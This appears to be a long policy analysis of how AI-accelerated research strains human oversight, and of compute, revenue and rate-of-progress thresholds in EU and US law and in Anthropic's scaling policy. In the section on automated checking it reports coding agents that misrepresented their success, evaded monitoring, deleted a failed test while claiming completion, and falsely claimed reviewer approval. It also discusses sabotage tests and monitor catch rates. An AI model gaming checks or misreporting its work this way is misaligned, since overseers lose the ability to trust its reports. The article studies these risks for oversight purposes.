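At eight times the old output, the increase that Anthropic reported for its own engineers, the backlog of unread code grows each day by as much as the reviewers can read in a day. After a month of 20 working days, they are 20 days behind. To keep up, each engineer would have to review for four hours a day instead of two. At 16 times the old output, reviewing would take the whole working day.

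The backlog stays at zero until output has more than quadrupled, so it gives little warning. The share of review capacity in use rises much earlier. Delays also lengthen before capacity runs out, because real work arrives unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use, so the wait is nine times as long at 90% as at 50%.

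Busy reviewers can also avoid a backlog by reading less carefully. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between the two periods.

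| Who or what wrote the change | Share reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People, with no detected AI use | about 80%, as before | 46% |
| People, with detected AI use | typically about 8 points lower | 36% |
| Accounts that submit changes in bulk | below 30%, down from about 50% | too few comments to compare reliably |

Reviewers still look at most changes but comment much less on each line. If a contributor produces 2.8 times as much code and receives 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments rises only about 1.3-fold. For contributors who use AI, whose output tripled, the total hardly rises. This calculation is rough because it combines medians with pooled averages, but the result is what one would expect if reviewers' time had stayed nearly constant while the amount of code grew.

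Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers pay less attention. Some of the new code may need fewer corrections, and automated reviewers may have taken over routine remarks. The difference in review rates between changes with and without AI also disappears when each contributor counts equally. Bodkin and colleagues identified the bulk accounts by volume, without checking whether they used AI.

### Letting AI do the checking

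Automated monitoring needs compute instead of reviewers' hours, and it already works far better than people at some tasks. Until Anthropic made an automatic mode the default, Claude Code asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, describes a later Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%.

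Growth in AI activity could cancel this improvement. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, people would miss 864 and the automated check would miss 110. If AI use grew eightfold and dangerous commands grew in proportion, the automated check would miss 880, slightly more than people would have missed at the start. The error rate has to halve every time activity doubles to keep the number of missed commands constant.

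The 89% may also not hold for an AI that tries to avoid detection. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A person who reads only the agent's summary would miss these cases.

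Automated code review catches some bugs that human engineers miss, but it still misses many. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on claude.ai.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

When AI speeds up only one part of a process, another part can become the bottleneck. In computer security, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defense had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

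A count published in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, or about 22 for every fixed one.

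More compute can find more flaws, but maintainers then have to confirm each report, check that a repair breaks nothing else and release a new version. Counting flaws found per year or per dollar would make the project look very successful even if its list of unfixed flaws kept growing.

These two totals don't show how quickly maintainers are falling behind, or whether they still are. Many of the reports may have been recent, and the ledger may not yet have included some fixes. Monthly counts of new reports and completed fixes would show both.

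AI can speed up repairs too, especially when the organization using it controls the software. The 800 fixes Claude made in April were to Anthropic's own systems, so one company could find the errors, approve the changes and deploy them. Maintainers elsewhere have to check reports and repairs from a model that somebody else runs.

### Measuring whether people understand the work

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several of them cover oversight:

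- the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight systems catch in controlled tests
- the time researchers spend reviewing AI's work
- the number of times AI systems try to subvert real research
- the actions that AI may take without human approval
- the share of AI-written work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it

The defect rate is the most direct measure of the oversight gap, but it is among the hardest to collect. A company has to decide what counts as a defect and track which work AI wrote, and some defects appear only long after people have approved the work.

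In Chan and colleagues' classification, the way a company divides its compute among activities and the share of its research budget that goes to compute measure only how much of the research is done by AI. A company that doubles the compute used by its AI researchers could be widening the oversight gap or using the extra AI labor to close it.

Anthropic's September measurements include its ability to oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do on its systems. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that such oversight has become harder because one agent may hand out dozens of tasks to others. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations verify its figures from inside the company.

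Bodkin and colleagues object that neither Anthropic's measurements nor similar ones from OpenAI show whether employees understand the work they approve. They consider the rate at which people step in to correct an agent the closest substitute. Anthropic's staff corrected Claude less and less over the year to spring 2026, but this could mean either that Claude made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and could count one as a success only if the user had not needed to make corrections, so an inattentive user could raise the success rate.

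Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly through "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Without AI's help, they would have to explain the research's design, how it works and what they found. They would not have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field knows. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the research until they could show that they understood it.

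The number of audits needed does not grow with the amount of code. If a share p of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A fixed team of auditors could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding even if AI wrote a hundred times as much code. But the team would leave most projects unexamined, and a single badly understood project could do harm. Nobody has tried the method at a leading AI company, and the grading standards are untested.

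### Does slow adoption leave more time?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

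If they are right, counting doublings of capability per legislative cycle exaggerates how far behind lawmakers are. Suppose capability doubles every 129 days but the number of businesses relying on it doubles every two years. A two-year legislative process would span 5.7 doublings of capability but only one of use.

This is much less reassuring when AI companies use their own models. Their staff can use a new model before its release and build their own tools around it. In the first half of 2026, code merged per person at Anthropic doubled about every three and a half months. That was slightly faster than METR's capability trend, so even if it overstates the growth in useful work, slow adoption was not holding back AI use there.

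Some of the argument still applies inside these companies. METR found that AI at Anthropic was mainly helping researchers, not replacing them. People still decide which problems to study and which results to trust. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see AI lagging on open-ended tasks like these.

Slow change in organizations can also make oversight harder. Maintainers with thousands of reported flaws to work through are slow to fix them, and an attacker can use AI to exploit one without waiting for businesses to reorganize. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

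### Which measures give early warning?

For laws and other responses that take a fixed amount of time, the calendar rate shows how large a gap oversight has to close, though it measures only how fast AI is moving, not how good the oversight is. Compute and labor arguably show whether that gap is about to widen. The calendar rate is a poor guide to human review, because a company can produce eight times as much code with the same model by running more copies of it.

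METR found that training compute was not growing faster than before, so it would have given no warning of the faster progress at Anthropic. Compute for running AI researchers is a more promising measure, because a company has to set it aside before the AI can do any work. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Reviewers' hours could not have grown nearly that fast, so this growth was a strong sign that people would check less of the work themselves. Some of that compute may have been used for automated review, though, so the work did not necessarily go unchecked.

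Labor measures were better at showing the strain on oversight. The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic was public by July, four months before METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. Anyone who compared the increase with the number of engineers could have seen that pressure on reviewers was growing. The most useful figure would be the amount of AI-written work per hour of human review.

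Even that figure could fail to show a sudden change. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened. If AI did nearly all of the research but one essential task still needed people, automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the share of work done by AI. CSET also doubts that better data would settle whether progress will accelerate or level off, because experts who disagree about how research works would interpret the same data differently.

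A company could instead compare its models' capability with its ability to oversee them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI companies agree on capability limits and not cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is open to developing shared measures. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as "good enough". One way to define it would be a high catch rate in sabotage tests, provided that the test sabotage was as hard to catch as real attempts by the newest models.

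## Which quantities do laws use as triggers?

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute as their trigger, sometimes together with revenue. The EU has extra rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP combined with a company's yearly revenue. All of these triggers apply once a quantity passes a fixed value, however quickly it got there. None of these laws uses research labor as a trigger.

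### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

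A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer cannot get an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its case. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

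The guidelines also explain what to count:

| Counts toward the 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Experiments that only teach researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose weights went into the new one | Training the parent model in distillation |
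| | Safety tests and other evaluations |

One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines list a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that training achieves half of that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

Estimates may be off by 30%, so a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used slightly more than 10^25. The company must estimate the run's compute before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, so regulators can hear about a model before it has been trained.

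The exclusions leave out much of what produces a model's capability, including most research compute, which can be several times the training compute. A distilled model's total also excludes its parent model's compute, except for the compute used to generate private training data for the distilled model.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Few modifications come close, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

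These rules are now enforceable. Amendments in 2026 delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the National Law Review reports that they left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

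The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text from late July. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

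### Compute and money in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above either threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

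California's SB 1047 originally used 10^26 FLOP too. Critics objected that the threshold would cover more and more developers as compute got cheaper, so legislators added a second condition requiring the training compute to cost at least $100 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, so the dollar test would have been stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

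A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the company and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties.

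The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in compute spending. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced it with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
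| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of training compute | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these triggers uses research labor. When the Commission designates a model, it can also consider the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users, but the list doesn't include researchers or their hours. Labor would be an awkward trigger because a company could change its count by giving people new job titles, and there is no agreed way to count the work that AI does.

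### Dates and deadlines

Some legal triggers depend only on the calendar. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. That is 15 months after Newsom signed the law, and at the rate since 2023, the time horizon would double about three and a half times in that period. The department can only recommend changes, which legislators have to pass.

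A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. At the same rate, the time horizon grows by about 17% in 30 days, so a company loses little progress by waiting. Thirty days is short for testers, because two specialists spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system alone.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. No published number triggered that decision, so other developers could not have known in advance whether the same would happen to them.

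### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to manipulate, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker and probably less dangerous model. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts startups and universities.

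Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models for testing, and using the test results rather than compute to decide which safeguards a company must adopt. Their reason is that compute is linked to risk only indirectly. More compute lowers the loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. If each of these links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. EU law on online platforms uses user numbers in a similar way, since a platform that passes 45 million monthly users must assess its risks.

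The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive, come too late to govern training and can miss abilities that a model hides. Effective compute tracks capability better than raw compute does, and some companies use it internally, but there is no standard way to measure it, and checking it may require access to trade secrets. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter, every new model would need costly testing, which would hurt startups most.

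### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for a fixed compute threshold. Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without much more compute, and risk also depends on how people use the model. One of the primer's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

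These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. The Commission's guidelines describe a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and one with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10^22. Heim and Koessler accept some of Hooker's points but reply that she overlooks that regulators mainly use thresholds to decide which models to examine. That answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, but dangerous models below the threshold still wouldn't be selected for testing.

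Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's science office, objected to the incentives that compute thresholds create. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, he contrasts compute with the capital that determines how strictly US regulators treat a bank. Banks generally want to grow, but AI developers already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

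So far, the largest companies have mostly used their savings to build stronger models. Their compute spending grows three- to fourfold per year, which suggests they aren't trying to stay small. Ball's argument fits companies close to the threshold better, since they could avoid a good deal of paperwork by training slightly less or by distilling a larger model.

He also sees no good way to update a threshold. If regulators keep raising it, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without any oversight, but if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Transformer proposes raising it only after tests at the current level have found nothing dangerous. This works for spotting a new danger when it first appears, but Transformer sets aside how to respond once cheaper models can pose the same danger.

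Reasoning models have strengthened the critics' case. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, though an old model may be unable to use 100,000 times as much inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer uses it.

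Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10% to 20% for all training after pretraining, and many observers expected the share to rise. If models learn continuously while people use them, their training compute will keep growing for as long as they are in use. States could also disagree about what to count, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

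### How a fixed threshold decays

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / (yearly gain from methods)^t

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then miss new models with the capability that led legislators to choose that number. How quickly the threshold becomes outdated depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

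| Yearly gain from methods | FLOP needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60-fold (MIRI's upper estimate) | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

At the tenfold rate, the capability would need only 10^23 FLOP after two years, which is the level above which the Commission considers a language model "general-purpose". MIRI's catch-up rate is arguably the relevant one for misuse.

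A threshold set in dollars becomes outdated even faster than one set in compute, because chips also get cheaper. If methods improve threefold per year and computing performance per dollar improves by 30%, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 15 in two years. A developer could then spend about $6.6 million to match a model that originally cost $100 million to train, the dollar threshold in SB 1047.

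Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast regulators should lower the threshold. A capability may become less dangerous as defenses improve, or may turn out to have been harmless. A lower threshold also covers more small developers. The threshold has to fall if the rule is meant to catch every model with a known dangerous ability, but it has to rise if the rule is meant to watch for new dangers at the frontier.

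The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which suggests that it is meant more for monitoring the frontier. A threshold that matched this definition would have risen since 2023.

### How many models will pass the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold per year, assumed that training released models would take 40% of it at first and 30% later, and divided that share among large and small models as it was divided in 2017–2023. The table gives their median totals, with 90% intervals in brackets.

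| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and the EU's threshold would cover more than five times as many by the end of 2028. Each year also adds more models than the year before. A regulator with a fixed staff would have to spend less time on each one or look closely at only some of them.

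Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell within its intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast. The totals also differ from the number of models a law would cover, because some models never reach the European market and the database they used leaves out less notable ones.

### A threshold tied to the largest model

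Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models per year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Regulators could plan their staffing around a steady number of models, and legislators would not have to keep updating the threshold.

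A moving threshold makes it harder for developers to know whether the rules will cover their models. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trains a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is not covered, although it is no safer than one trained with the same compute before the change. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the threshold for three months at a time, an example Kumar and Manning give. They would also need to know the largest model's training compute, a figure most leading developers no longer publish.

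The compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls further below a relative threshold each year than below a static one. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold per year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. After two years, a relative threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP has risen to 2.5 × 10^26, while the capability it first captured takes only 1.1 × 10^24. A developer could build a model with that capability using less than half a percent of the compute that triggers the rules. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between relative and static thresholds depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier.

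### Regulating companies by research spending

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead of models. Their rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They give the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

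Their main reason is that many risks don't come from a single model. A company could let a foreign government steal its research secrets, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its systems, or combine two models that are dangerous only together. Rules for companies can cover all of these without defining when an updated model counts as a new one. They also avoid discouraging developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, as rules triggered by finding one would.

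The paper also describes a hybrid in which training one very large model triggers duties for the whole company. SB 53, signed less than three months later, works in much the same way but adds a revenue test.

A company could disguise its research spending by splitting it among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. It is harder to decide how to count compute paid for with credits, or chips that serve customers by day and run experiments at night. These decisions matter little for OpenAI, whose research spending in 2025 was far above the $1 billion threshold under any accounting method, but they could determine whether the law covers a company near it.

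A spending threshold is harder to apply to companies with mixed businesses. Google is probably large enough that the exact split of its spending doesn't matter, but the split could determine whether a carmaker that spends $1.5 billion on AI is covered. The proposed wording counts only work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so regulators would have to decide how much of a driving system's development qualifies. A revenue test avoids this accounting but doesn't measure AI work. Many supermarket chains have revenue over $500 million, which is why California and New York also require 10^26 FLOP. A revenue test also misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, although the laboratory would still have the lighter duties under SB 53.

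Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. But a company whose research budget quadruples every year goes from $100 million to $1 billion in about 20 months. Unless spending growth slows, a fixed spending threshold would therefore also cover more and more companies.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that companies behind the frontier may spend too little to be covered. On the 2025 figures given earlier, Z.ai was spending about $510 million per year on development compute and staff together, and MiniMax about $250 million, so neither would have reached $1 billion. Their models trail the leading ones, but a trailing model can still reach the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.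 They argue that strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse, a measure that works regardless of who trained the model or what it cost.

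## Could a rule be triggered by the speed of progress itself?

Anthropic already has such a rule. The threshold in its safety policy is met when sustained progress reaches twice its fastest earlier rate and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In August 2026 the company judged that it had not met this threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had. But the rule does not force Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic measures its own rate of progress. Outsiders could check a cap on research compute more easily, but such a cap might achieve little if AI labor can replace experiments.

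### How Anthropic's threshold changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Early versions required the company to reassess its models thoroughly after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after a fixed period of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) explains that this period was set in calendar time because the company had no way to measure the improvements themselves. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the period was three months at first, and one round of tests finished three days late. The company extended the period to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

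Faster progress would affect only one of the two conditions. Version 2.1 assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold per year and that better algorithms add a further 2.8-fold. At those rates, effective compute quadruples in just under seven months. At double the pace, it would quadruple in less than three and a half months, so tests would have to become more frequent, but the six-month interval would stay the same.

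Version 2.1 also contained a true rate trigger. The effective training compute of the world's most capable model had to grow as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average from three factors:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (improvements after pretraining) ≈ 35-fold per year

Two such years give 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. A factor of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550-fold, and a factor of 5 at about 3,500-fold.

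Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the threshold as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach. With the labor exponent of 0.55 used earlier, doubling productivity makes methods improve only about 1.5 times as fast if compute stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to the rate of progress in overall capabilities. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold per year, doubled progress means roughly 81-fold growth in a year.

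The baseline changed again in July. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy compared actual progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also compares it with the fastest rate the company has observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

Suppose a laboratory gained 10 index points a year before it had AI help. Ideas have since become harder to find, so it would now gain only 5 a year without AI, but it still gains 10 with it. Under version 3.1 the laboratory has crossed the threshold, because AI has doubled its progress. Under version 3.4 it would have to gain 20 points a year to cross it. Anthropic's reason is that AI here only offsets a slowdown, so the trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which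 AI improves AI ever faster. The reason is sensible, but it means that AI can account for half of a laboratory's progress without the threshold being crossed.

| Version | What has to double | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Growth in the best model's effective training compute | Average for 2018–2024 | No separate test |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress in overall capabilities | Expected progress without much AI help | Plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress "could" accelerate further |
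| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress in overall capabilities | The same, and the fastest earlier sustained rate | Plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration "seems likely" |

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

The dispute began with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In its May review, METR accepted this conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

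The next report came out on August 14 and covered models as of July 15. Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the company was less confident about this. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports one reason for doubt, which was that the company's models had reached the top of the clearest tests. Anthropic was more open about the uncertainty in the unpublished version, which Brinsa quotes as saying that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

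In early November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5, METR reported that the July models had plausibly crossed it already. Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had crossed it, based on METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled. On November 9, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

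A day later, Anthropic amended the prospectus again. In the new text, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic says it has determined that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it has observed from current models. Zinner points out that this can be consistent with the statement about Mythos 5.2, because that statement is about a single model and the amended prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

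Anthropic and its critics now agree that the company has crossed the threshold, but they disagree about when. If the July models had already crossed it, 118 days passed before Anthropic said so, which is nearly as long as the time horizon has recently taken to double.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Under version 2.1, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models. It would also have needed a documented case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic promised in the policy not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards, although a footnote allowed it to lower them if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

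Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and risk reports with outside review. Security against the strongest state-backed attackers appears only among the industry recommendations.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic has to catch up with their standards. If rivals are close behind and careless, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to delay. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would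 set the pace of development.

Anthropic must commission an outside review if a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has found to cross the threshold. It must also commission one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, asks, though that review may stay private. So unless the Trust asks, no outside review is required when Anthropic finds that a model has not crossed the threshold. The November announcement makes the rule about redacted reports harder to apply, because the rule covers particular models, while the announcement was about expected models and the company's overall speed.

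### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two thresholds for AI that improves itself. The lower one was based on labor, and a model reached it if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model reached the higher one if it was a superhuman AI researcher, or if it sped up progress enough that, for several months, a generational improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

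Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating" and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A company that sped up by a factor of 1.9, METR's estimate, would be close to that example and to Anthropic's threshold, but far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. A fivefold speedup is easier to distinguish from noise, but a company that sustains it for several months will have made as much progress as it would have made in well over a year at the old pace.

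### Late detection and movable baselines

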